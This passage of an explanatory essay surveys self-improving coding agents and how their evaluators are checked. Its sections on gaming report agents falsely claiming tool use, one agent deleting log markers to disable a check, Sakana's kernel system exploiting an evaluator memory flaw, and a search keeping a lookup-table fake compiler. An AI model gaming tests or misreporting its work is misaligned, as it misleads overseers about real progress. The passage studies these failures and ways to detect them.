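The Huxley machine also saves effort by testing agents on one task at a time, so it can switch to an older agent after any test. The Darwin machine gives each new agent a whole batch of tasks, even if the agent fails the early ones. The Huxley machine creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to a fixed power, is at least the number of agents. With a power of 0.6, 100 tests allow about 16 agents and 800 tests about 55.

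In a comparison on SWE-bench Verified using GPT-5 mini, the Huxley machine's best agent solved 56.7 per cent of the tasks, against 50.0 and 53.3 per cent for the best agents from two earlier methods. However, one of those methods, SICA, ran into repeated errors after using 45 per cent of its computing budget. With the stronger GPT-5, the Huxley machine's agent matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite, a different selection of tasks.

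Wang and colleagues also prove that the system could make the same choices as the original Gödel machine if it had an exact measure of how good each clade's best future agent would be. The proof assumes that finding proofs uses no resources, that every edit uses the same amount and that only the final agent matters. In practice, the system has to estimate this measure from the descendants it has already tested, so the theorem explains why the measure is sensible but doesn't guarantee good choices.

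### Learning from other agents' attempts

An agent in the Darwin machine inherits code only from its own ancestors, so a useful tool in one branch may never reach the others. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) evolved agents in pairs to address this. The two agents pool their past code changes and records of tasks they failed, and each then uses the whole pool to edit its own harness. The system favours agents that score well and solve a different mix of tasks from their nearest rivals.

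The paired system's best agent solved 71.0 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7 per cent for a system based on the Darwin machine that produced the same number of agents. The researchers identified nine tools that had driven the improvements. The paired system's best agent had eight of them, while the best agent from the Darwin-based system had five. The four it lacked existed in other branches of that system, which it could not draw on.

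The size of the advantage is less certain. A score of 56.7 per cent matches 34 tasks out of 60 but no whole number out of the benchmark's 500, so the two scores may come from different sets of tasks. One useful patch is named "docutils_debug", after a library that the documentation tool Sphinx relies on. Half of the 50 tasks that guided the evolution involve Sphinx, so the patch may help much less on other projects.

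Weng and colleagues also report that their agents match or beat the best human-designed harnesses. The evolved agents scored 71.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, against 71.8 per cent for the human-designed harnesses, and 88.3 per cent on Polyglot, against 52.0 per cent. But the human-designed harnesses used GPT-5, and the evolved agents were using Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the end, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the harness.

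The change of model also makes it harder to tell whether the system got better at improving itself, which is the decisive test. Weng and colleagues take the faster progress in the middle and later stages as a sign that it did. But they replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Sonnet 4.5 two-thirds of the way through the SWE-bench run and halfway through the Polyglot run, so at least some of the late progress probably came from the new model.

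*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Huxley machine's way of choosing parent agents but gives the editor better evidence. Earlier systems typically base an edit on one failed attempt at one task. The Mendel machine can also compare one agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task.

A simplified example shows why this helps. Suppose a task needs five parts of the harness to work and one of them is faulty. When the task fails, a random guess at the faulty part has a one in five chance of being right. If the same fault causes a second task to fail, and that task uses only two of the five parts, the chance rises to one in two. Liu and colleagues prove a more general version of this result, but only for comparisons that narrow down the fault.

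The system raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6, a fairly small model, from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent, above the published score for GPT-5. The same harness reached 96.9 per cent with the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Liu and colleagues say that comparisons help because they leave the editor fewer possible faults to consider, and that the editor itself does not become more skilful. The higher scores are therefore not evidence that each agent is better than the last at making successors.

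### Improving the editor

The Darwin machine benefits from testing its agents on coding, the same skill they need to edit their harnesses. If the benchmark tested poetry, an agent could improve at it without getting better at editing code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, therefore built agents with two parts in one program. One part does the task, and the other edits the program, including its own code. The editing part also decides what to change, whereas the Darwin machine uses a fixed routine designed by the researchers for this.

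On Polyglot, the hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin machine had, but they were more useful outside coding. In one task, agents predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The hyperagents reached 71 per cent accuracy, while the Darwin machine's typical score was zero. A version of the Darwin machine that people had adapted to the task reached 59 per cent, which was not significantly different statistically from the hyperagents' score.

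Zhang and colleagues then ran something very close to the decisive test. They took agents that had evolved on predicting acceptances and on a robotics task, and gave them a new job, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Each editor had 50 attempts to produce a better grader and could not edit itself during the test:

| Editor | Task-solving part at the start | Typical gain in accuracy |
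|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0 points |
| From the hand-adapted Darwin machine | Same source | 0 points |
| Original | Evolved hyperagent | 10 points |
| Evolved hyperagent | Original | 62 points |
| Evolved hyperagent | Evolved hyperagent | 63 points |

The graders typically all started at zero, so the editors had the same room to improve. Almost all of the benefit came from the evolved editor, which had added a record of how scores changed between versions and a memory for explanations and plans. In one note, it wrote that a recent edit had gone too far and made the agent accept 94 per cent of papers, and it planned stricter rules for the next version.

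The zero starting score also makes the result look more dramatic than it is. The original grader failed because its answers were in the wrong format, so an editor could raise the score a lot by fixing that. Even so, the original editor typically failed to fix it in 50 attempts.

The advantage shrank in a longer experiment, in which the editors could also improve themselves. The system that started with evolved agents improved much faster at first, but after 200 rounds it had reached 64 per cent and the one that started from scratch had reached 61 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues accept that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

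### Improving without benchmark scores

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) removed benchmark scores from the self-improvement loop. Its system, ELITE, reads the current agent's source code and proposes seven improvements. It applies each one separately to that agent, compares the resulting programs, and writes a single new agent that combines the compatible ideas. The new agent replaces the current one if it passes basic automatic checks, such as whether it compiles and can use its tools.

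In one round, for example, the agent's tool for running commands did not report the exit code that shows whether a command failed, and it stalled when a command produced a lot of output. One proposed version fixed the first fault and another fixed the second. ELITE combined the two, and the new tool returned 100,000 lines of output along with the correct exit code.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley machines on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified. All three started with the same agent and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The researchers then tested the final agents on two benchmarks that had played no part in the evolution. The scores are averages of three runs:

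| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Task attempts during evolution | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| Darwin machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | $45 |
| Huxley machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | $8 |

ELITE finished within two tasks of the Huxley machine on SWE-bench Pro without access to any scores. The other two benchmarks are more informative, because the Darwin and Huxley machines had used the same 60 Pro tasks both to guide their evolution and to measure the result. Their gains almost disappeared on those two benchmarks. With a different model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, some of their gains carried over, but ELITE's carried over better.

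The original Darwin experiment had better results on unfamiliar tasks. An agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, compared with 14.2 per cent for the initial agent. But the initial agent was very weak, so almost any general repair would have helped. Improvements to a stronger initial agent may be more specific to the benchmark.

ELITE's progress slowed quickly in the run that Ren and colleagues examined most closely. The first accepted update raised the Pro score from 60.0 to 81.7 per cent. Four more updates added 5.0 points between them, and two of the four made the agent worse. If each gain had been a fixed fraction of the one before, that fraction, k, would have been about 0.19, close to the 0.2 in Yudkowsky's example of a time-limited compiler. Six of the seven improvements in the first update would each have raised the score to at least 76.7 per cent on its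 own, which suggests that the starting harness had some obvious faults.

Gains did not come mostly at the start in a run with a better starting harness and the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5. The agent solved 43 of the 60 tasks before any updates, 44 after the first accepted update, 48 after the third and 50 after the sixth, although with so few tasks, a difference of one or two could be luck. The experiments also compare ways of choosing and combining edits, so they do not include the decisive test, which would compare early editors with late ones.

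The company Weco said in July 2026 that its AIDE² agent had beaten two years of expert tuning in eight days. This suggests a large saving in skilled work, but the decisive test is whether the agent's final version could achieve more in another eight days than its first version could from the same starting point.

### A better harness or a better model

An evolved harness can run with a different language model, which makes it possible to compare the value of self-editing with that of a new model. Zhang and colleagues did this with the Darwin machine:

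| Benchmark | Model | First harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the evolution) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the evolution) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

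On SWE-bench, the newer Claude model scored no higher than the older one with the original harness, but 9.5 points higher with the evolved harness. The original harness had apparently limited its performance. On Polyglot, replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.7 Sonnet added 21.4 points, more than the entire self-editing process had, and the evolved harness then added only 1.2. Zhang and colleagues present these results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models, but on Polyglot most of the improvements seem to have compensated for weaknesses that the Claude models did not have.

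ELITE's results also depend heavily on the model. With the initial agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 60.0 per cent of the Pro tasks and Qwen-3.7-Plus solved 33.3 per cent. Self-editing raised Qwen's score to 45.6 per cent, still well below DeepSeek's starting score. DeepSeek gained about twice as many points from self-editing as Qwen did, so the stronger model made better use of the loop, as in STOP.

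A harness can sometimes matter more than the model, as the Mendel machine's result with Qwen3.6 shows. But this kind of harness improvement leaves the model unchanged, so once the agent has good tools, sees the right information and checks its work, the remaining failures are more likely to come from the model's own limits.

### What stays fixed

None of these systems changes its language model's weights. In principle, an agent could rewrite the code that trains its model and then train a new one. Zhang and colleagues left this for future work in *Darwin Gödel Machine* because it would take a great deal of computing power. The agents therefore depend on AI companies for the language models that do most of their reasoning.

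People also design the process around the agent. The Darwin machine cannot change how it selects parents or maintains its archive. The hyperagents could edit much more of themselves, but the main experiments fixed their tasks, tests and rules for choosing parents. A preliminary experiment also let them work on how parents were chosen. ELITE does without benchmark scores, but researchers still chose its instructions, automatic checks and number of proposals. Without the checks, its final agents did worse than the agent it started with.

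Other projects have loosened different restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which can replace parts of its own code while it is running, and Live-SWE-Agent, which makes new tools in the middle of a task. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that evolves the evaluators as well as the agents. One run produced an agent that writes research papers and two that review them.

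These loops can still be autonomous, but the fixed parts limit what the agents can improve. So far, researchers have made most of the changes to those parts, including the Huxley machine's clades, the pooling of experience, the Mendel machine's comparisons and ELITE's way of combining edits. The best examples of agents making such improvements themselves are the hyperagents' memory and score-tracking.

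The benchmark is the hardest part to free from human control, because an agent that can change its own test may make it easier. But a fixed benchmark eventually stops being informative. The Mendel machine's agent scores 93.3 per cent on Polyglot, so even a far better successor could gain less than 7 points. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues suggest generating harder tasks as the agents improve.

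## How a change is judged without a person

Harder tasks can keep a benchmark informative, but they do not make its scores reliable. A person who reviews every change may catch a bad one that has passed the tests. An autonomous loop has no such reviewer, and each change that the evaluator accepts becomes the starting point for the next round. How far the loop can run unattended therefore depends on how reliable its evaluator is.

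### Three ways to check one change

Suppose a program halves whole numbers, and someone proposes replacing the division with a shift, a faster instruction that moves all the bits one place to the right. Both give the same result for 10, but not for −3. In the language C, division rounds towards zero and gives −1, while the shift rounds down and gives −2.

A compiler can use a rewrite rule to replace division by a power of two with a bit shift. Its developers worked out in advance when the shift is safe, so the compiler uses it only for numbers that can't be negative, or adds a correction for those that can. Such a change is correct by construction, so nobody has to check it each time. But if the developers got the rule wrong, the compiler repeats their mistake wherever the rule applies.

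Tests run the new version on sample inputs. Suppose it replaces division by two, rounded toward zero, with a right shift. The shift gives the correct result for 0, 7, 10 and −4, but fails on negative odd numbers. Random tests would soon include one, since a quarter of all signed 32-bit integers are negative and odd. A fault that affects only one of the 4.3 billion possible inputs is much harder to find. A million random tests have about one chance in 4,300 of hitting it.

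A proof that two versions of a program agree covers every input. An equivalence checker turns both versions into formulas and uses an automatic solver to search for a number on which they differ. Suppose one version divides a signed integer by 2, rounding toward zero, and the other shifts its bits right by one place. The solver would return a counterexample such as −3, for which the first version gives −1 and the second gives −2. If the second version adds 1 to negative numbers before shifting, no counterexample exists, and the solver can prove that the two versions always agree. The optimiser Souper checks its replacements this way. For larger programs with loops, the solver may never reach an answer.

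The proof does not show that the shift is faster. Speed usually has to be measured, so a loop that proves every change correct still needs to time the code.

### How noise can look like progress

Two timings of the same program rarely match, because other running programs and the processor's temperature affect its speed. Suppose a program takes 10 seconds, an agent writes 100 variants that are exactly as fast, and timing errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds. The loop times each variant once and keeps the fastest. The lowest of 100 such timings is typically about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, or 10 − 2.5 × 0.2 = 9.5 seconds. The loop therefore reports a gain of 5 per cent, although no variant is faster than the original.

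| Equally good variants | Best time, one timing each | Best time, average of 25 timings each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.69 seconds | 9.94 seconds |
| 100 | 9.50 seconds | 9.90 seconds |
| 1,000 | 9.35 seconds | 9.87 seconds |

Testing more candidates makes the false gain larger. Averaging 25 timings for each candidate makes it five times smaller. Timing the winner again removes it, because the new timings average 10 seconds.

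The mistake also affects later rounds. If the loop keeps 9.5 seconds as the time to beat, a variant that really takes 9.8 seconds has only about a 7 per cent chance of beating it on a single timing, so the loop would usually reject a real improvement. If the loop instead times the winner again at the start of each round and multiplies the reported gains, ten rounds produce an apparent saving of 40 per cent even though the program has not improved.

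Both the work that Weco's AIDE² agent does on each task and the scoring of that work vary by chance. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, warn that one noisy comparison can derail the rest of the search. To avoid choosing results that scored well by luck, the final agent had added its own rule, which subtracted a penalty from unusually high scores. When the researchers replayed the rule, they found that it had not affected any choice, because the penalty never changed the order of the scores.

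### Gaming the evaluator

Even perfectly repeatable measurements can mislead. A search that reuses the same tests many times favours changes that happen to suit them, which is called overfitting. Overfitting probably explains why two self-editing agents in Ren and colleagues' comparison lost most of their gains on unfamiliar benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues point out that using related tasks to create changes, select them and report the results can make adaptation to the tests look like general progress.

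A coding agent can also game a benchmark more directly, by disabling its checks. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents sometimes reported using a tool when they had not, and Zhang and colleagues rewarded those that stopped doing so. The evaluator used markers in the logs to identify real tool use. One agent raised its score by removing the markers, which disabled the check without solving the problem. The researchers could trace what had happened because the system's archive keeps every version of the code.

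In a more public case, in February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels for Nvidia chips. *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025) quotes Sakana's claim that the system produced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. Outside readers then tested the kernels. Sakana's post, reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, credited one of them, a Twitter user called main_horse, with helping to show that the system had found a way to cheat. The system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluator that sometimes let kernels avoid the correctness check.

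The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists a similar trick among the common ways of gaming its kernel benchmark. The evaluator first runs the original program to get the right answers, then runs the new kernel. A kernel that does nothing may receive memory that still contains those answers. The evaluator reads them as the kernel's output, marks them correct, and records an extremely fast time.

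Sakana apologised, strengthened its evaluator and said it would revise its results, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. Seven months later, its researchers published a new evaluator and a more cautious estimate in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran their system on 200 KernelBench tasks and found an average speed-up of 3.13-fold, which fell to 1.49-fold when they excluded tasks with loopholes. The loopholes had allowed some kernels to show false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

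The new evaluator runs each kernel with different inputs and starting values, and times it in more than one way. Language models also screen kernels before they are tested on real chips. In trials on small sets of kernels, the screening models judged 73 to 82 per cent of them correctly, depending on the type of error. This is accurate enough to save testing time, but the tests are still needed.

People found the problem in both cases, and in Sakana's case they were outside the company. At Poolside, another AI company, staff became suspicious when a model in training gained 20 per cent on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend but did not improve on other benchmarks. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin traced the jump to project histories left in the test environment, where a model can look up how programmers fixed a bug. A loop could compare benchmark results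 automatically, but someone still had to work out why only one score had risen.

### How often scores mislead

In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, researchers at Weco measured how often gains on a visible score carry over to more realistic tests. Their agents sped up kernels in isolation, and the researchers then put the kernels into programs that train complete neural networks. In 73.8 per cent of cases, the kernel ran faster on its own but either failed in the training program or did not make it faster. On ALE-Bench, a set of problems such as scheduling and packing, 46.8 per cent of the optimisations improved the visible score but not the hidden one.

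The gap between the kernels' success rates on the visible and realistic tests widened with longer searches, from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Not all of this was cheating, because the study also counts it as gaming when a kernel really is faster but makes no difference to a training program, as may happen if the program spends little time on that kernel. In both cases, the loop records a gain that the user does not get.

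*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, studied larger programs. Coding agents built 30 kinds of software, from a small file reader to an operating system. They could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features in realistic ways. Nearly every agent scored almost perfectly on the visible tests. Among the worst tenth of results, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

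| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine C compiler from early in one search | 53% | 43% |
| "Compiler" that the same search chose instead | 97% | 0% |
| Database with separately built features | 100% | 35% |
| C compiler that Claude built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% |

The fake compiler was a 2,900-line lookup table. The agent had used GCC to find what each visible test program should output, and the table returned the stored answer. The search had already produced a genuine compiler but discarded it because it scored lower. Such blatant cheating was rare, and more often, as in the database, features that worked individually failed when combined.

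Claude's supervised compiler was not built for this benchmark. Its developers had tested it on more than 900 valid programs, and it handled valid code well. But it accepted invalid code that a C compiler should reject, such as a function call with too many arguments. The original tests had never checked for this, and human supervision had not corrected that omission.

Adding more visible tests did not reliably help. When the researchers added tests that combined features, the database's gap shrank from 35 points to 9, but the C compiler's gap grew by 25 points.

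### Making a score harder to game

One fairly successful approach is to hide the score that decides what to keep. In AIDE², agents improve their work using one set of results, while the system chooses between agents using another set that they never see. When Srikanth and colleagues tested the agents on 38 kernel problems from outside the search, the first agent gamed 55 per cent of them and the last gamed 32 per cent. An agent that people had developed over two years gamed 39 per cent, but the gap between it and the last AIDE² agent is only about three problems and could easily be luck.

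The last agent also patched a scoring program that crashed on all its test cases if a single case failed. This helped, but an agent that can change what happens after a failed test might also be able to hide the failure, so a person would want to review such a change.

Physical limits provide another check. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) estimates the shortest time in which a chip could do each job, and flags any result more than 10 per cent faster than that. It also reports that later attempts tend to inherit an exploit from an earlier one, so catching the first is especially valuable. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) checks code for attempts to change the timer before the code is run. Its prompts tell the agent not to cheat, but the system does not rely on the agent to obey.

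Asking an agent to review its own work gave mixed results in Weco's experiments. When the agent looked for signs of gaming after every apparent improvement, the rate of gaming fell from 78.5 to 59.1 per cent on kernels but rose from 44.1 to 64.8 per cent on ALE-Bench.

### Compilers that come with a proof

A proof about a compiler can cover every program it will ever translate. CompCert, whose first version dates from 2005, showed that such a proof was possible for what *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) calls a realistic, optimising C compiler. Its main theorem states that any machine code CompCert produces behaves as the source program allows. Its developers proved this for each stage of the translation and checked every logical step with a program called a proof assistant. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs take eight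 times as many lines as the compiler.

CompCert's own source code still has to be compiled into machine code, and a fault in the tools that do this could undermine the guarantee. CakeML, a verified compiler for a version of the ML language, largely avoids this problem. Its developers ran the compiler on its own source code inside a proof assistant, which produced both machine code and a theorem that this code correctly implements the verified compiler.

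This matters when a compiler compiles itself, because its errors can pass to the next version. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed how a compromised compiler could add a back door to new versions of itself, even when their source code was clean. CakeML's proof rules out such a difference between source and machine code, provided the proof checker and the hardware work correctly. But CakeML, like GCC, gains no new optimisations by compiling itself.

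### One fixed set of rules for every version

A 2026 proposal for safe self-improvement would use verified compilers in a loop that does change its own methods. It fixes one formal system at the start, consisting of a way to write statements, a way to write proofs, and a procedure for checking them. Everything the loop later creates must meet a proof requirement in that same system. For a compiler, a cycle could work like this:

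1. The loop starts with a compiler and a proof that it preserves the meaning of programs.
2. An AI system writes a new compiler with an extra optimisation, and a proof that it also preserves meaning.
3. The original checker examines the proof. If it finds a mistake, the loop rejects the new compiler.
4. If the proof is valid, the loop times the new compiler and the programs it produces, and keeps it if they are fast enough.

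Under the proposal, a proof that a suitable proof exists is also enough. Suppose the loop develops a faster checking program and proves that this program approves only statements provable in the original system. Later versions could then use the faster program without writing out every proof in full.

Because the proposal keeps the formal system fixed, the old version never has to show that a new version's logic is reliable. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot fully establish the reliability of an equally powerful successor. Later versions may find proofs in cleverer ways, but the rules for a valid proof stay the same.

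Proving only that a new compiler is correct is much less demanding than what Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must do, which is prove that a rewrite will be beneficial over the rest of the machine's lifetime. The compiler's usefulness can be measured with a timer. But the proof also guarantees less, since the loop could produce a thousand correct compilers without making any of them noticeably better at finding the next improvement.

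In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that writing proofs suits language models because an invalid proof does little harm. The checker rejects it and the model tries again. The checker is also a small program that people can verify separately. Speed is still a problem in the 2026 proposal, which describes several days as far too long to generate a verified compiler and calls for replacing current proof assistants with tools better suited to AI.

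### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, writing proofs took too much work for this kind of loop to be practical. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying seL4, a small operating-system core, required 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem showed that some proofs had become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work began with fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the system automatically turned these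 tests into formal specifications, and that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 test programs finish without crashing or misusing memory. The proofs hold only for inputs under 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. A fuzz test could never establish this, because it can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

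The comparison with seL4 exaggerates the saving, because seL4's developers proved that its code does everything its specification requires. A library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such logic bugs break unstated rules about how software should work and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

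### Choosing what to prove

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Suppose a sorting program's specification requires the output to be in order but does not require it to contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that specification. Even CompCert's theorem would hold for a compiler that rejected every program, since the theorem covers only cases in which the compiler produces code.

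In *The proof is in the spec*, Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus (2026), who work at a verification company, argue that the main difficulty is deciding what to model and what to require, now that proofs are becoming easier to produce. They discuss an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude write a formal model of one of Anthropic's programs, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They welcome the result but say it does not establish that the program is correct, because the proofs apply to the model, which may leave out something important about the real program.

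One reply is that people need to make this decision only once. A specification can be much shorter than the program, and a loop can reuse it for thousands of versions. Existing material can supply much of the specification. The fuzz tests provided specifications for the 123 libraries. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that Linux's zlib compression code follows the published standard for its data format. People wrote those tests and that standard, but did not have to write them again for the loop.

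In optimisation, the old program can serve as the specification. A faster sorting program only has to give the same output as the one it replaces, so nobody needs to define sorting. This preserves any bugs in the old program, but it stops the automated loop from adding new ones. The approach suits compilers and kernels, where the purpose is to do the same job in less time.

Proving that the old and new versions behave the same does not work for an agent that rewrites its harness to solve more problems, because the new agent must behave differently from the old one. A proof could still establish that the agent never edits its own evaluator or reads hidden answers. But nobody has a formal definition of a good programmer or researcher, so a loop that tries to produce one still needs tests to measure progress.

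## Whether code stays maintainable when machines write it

A change can pass every test and still make the next change harder. Suppose an agent adds gift orders to an online shop's program and copies the code that works out delivery charges instead of reusing it. The tests pass. When the shop later raises its charges, somebody has to edit both copies, and if they miss the new one, gift orders keep the old charge. Another agent may write an invoice page that works only because orders happen to arrive sorted by date. If a later agent stops sorting them to save time, it will break the invoices without having opened that page's code.

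Such costs accumulate. If each change makes every later one 1 per cent more expensive, a budget that would cover 100 changes at the original price pays for only about 70. A second budget of the same size pays for about 41 more, and a third for about 29. Human programmers face this too. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that maintenance makes up 60 to 80 per cent of what software costs over its lifetime. An agent that rewrites its own harness for hundreds of rounds would make the code it depends on more expensive to change.

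### A C compiler by sixteen agents

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Anthropic, February 2026), Nicholas Carlini describes how he had 16 agents write a large program, a C compiler in Rust, from scratch. The agents worked with very little supervision, and a short script restarted each one whenever it finished a task. With no agent in charge, each picked its next job, wrote a small file to claim it so that no other agent would take it, did the work and merged it into the shared code.

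The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6, and cost just under $20,000. It produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families, as well as the databases SQLite and Postgres and the game Doom. The compiler passed 99 per cent of the tests in most compiler test suites.

Even with all its optimisations on, Claude's compiler produced less efficient machine code than GCC did with all optimisations off. harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* reports a test in which SQLite took 10.3 seconds when compiled by GCC without optimisation and over two hours when compiled by Claude's compiler. This was one person's test of one set of database operations, so the 737-fold difference may be unusually large. The same tester could not build Linux, because the build failed when joining the compiled files. Carlini had warned that the agents' own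 tool for that job was still buggy, and he used GCC's in his demonstration. The compiler also relied on GCC for a small piece of code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own version took up over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32.

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the feedback the agents received. He found test suites, wrote scripts that built real programs, watched for repeated mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. When the agents began compiling Linux, all 16 hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. He solved this by having GCC compile most of the files and Claude's compiler the rest. If Linux then failed to run, the bug was in the files Claude's compiler had handled, so each agent could search a different set of files. He also had one agent merge duplicate code and another criticise the design.

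Near the end, new features frequently broke old ones. Carlini added automatic checks to keep such changes out of the shared code, then tried hard to remove the remaining limitations but only partly succeeded. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. The code may have become too tangled to extend, or the remaining problems may have been too hard for Opus 4.6. Giving the same model the same problems in a well-organised compiler would help distinguish between these explanations.

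Opinions of the source code were fairly good. Carlini thought it reasonable but far below an expert's standard. Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, reviewed it in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). Willison reports that Lattner was generally impressed and thinks design and stewardship become more important as AI automates coding.

The limit has moved with each model. Carlini found that the first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and that Opus 4.5 could pass large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Anthropic says the payments company Stripe used a later model, Claude Fable 5, across a codebase of 50 million lines, 500 times the size of the compiler, and reported that the model did months of engineering in days. That is a customer's impression of an early test, and it does not show how easy the code will be to change after hundreds of such jobs.

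### Extending the same program repeatedly

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) makes agents build on their own earlier code, whereas most coding benchmarks give an agent one task and then discard its code. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 steps. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files. Later steps add JavaScript and C++, searches based on the structure of code, automatic corrections, and three more languages. An agent that assumed in the first step that every file would be Python has to undo that assumption in the second.

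At each step, an agent in a fresh session receives the existing code and a description of what the program must now do, but never sees the tests. The description covers only inputs and outputs, so the agent chooses the internal design.

The researchers also measure the code itself. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overcomplicated functions. Each function gets a weight:

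weight = C × √L

A function's weight is C × √L, where L is its number of lines and C is its cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of independent routes through it. Erosion is the fraction of the program's total weight in functions with C above 10. A function with 12 routes and 100 lines weighs 12 × √100 = 120. If the rest of the program is four functions with 3 routes and 16 lines each, they weigh 48 together, and erosion is 120/168, or 0.71. Splitting the large function into several functions with C of 10 or less would reduce erosion to zero.

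None of the 15 models in the paper solved any problem from start to finish. Erosion rose in 77 per cent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. The average number of complicated functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7. The last step cost 2.2 times as much as the first. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, partly because the agent wrote near-identical code for each of seven options. The share of steps that passed their core tests fell from 64.6 to 35.5 per cent, though later steps may also be inherently harder.

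Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard from a company that supports the benchmark, has results for newer models. The last row gives the averages for 473 open-source projects that Orlanski and colleagues measured for comparison:

| Model | Steps passing all tests so far | Steps passing core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
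| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 14.3% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest effort | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Open-source projects | – | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

GPT-6 Astra scored highest on the strictest measure, but it passed 32 steps, only three more than GPT-5.5. Its code is less verbose than the average open-source project's, but its complexity is still much more concentrated.

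The strictest measure is severe because one uncorrected mistake in the second of five steps makes the last four all fail, however good the rest of the agent's code is. A real team would hear about the mistake from its users. The comparison with people is also rough, since the open-source projects were already established and the agents started from scratch. Erosion also increased over time in 53 per cent of the open-source projects.

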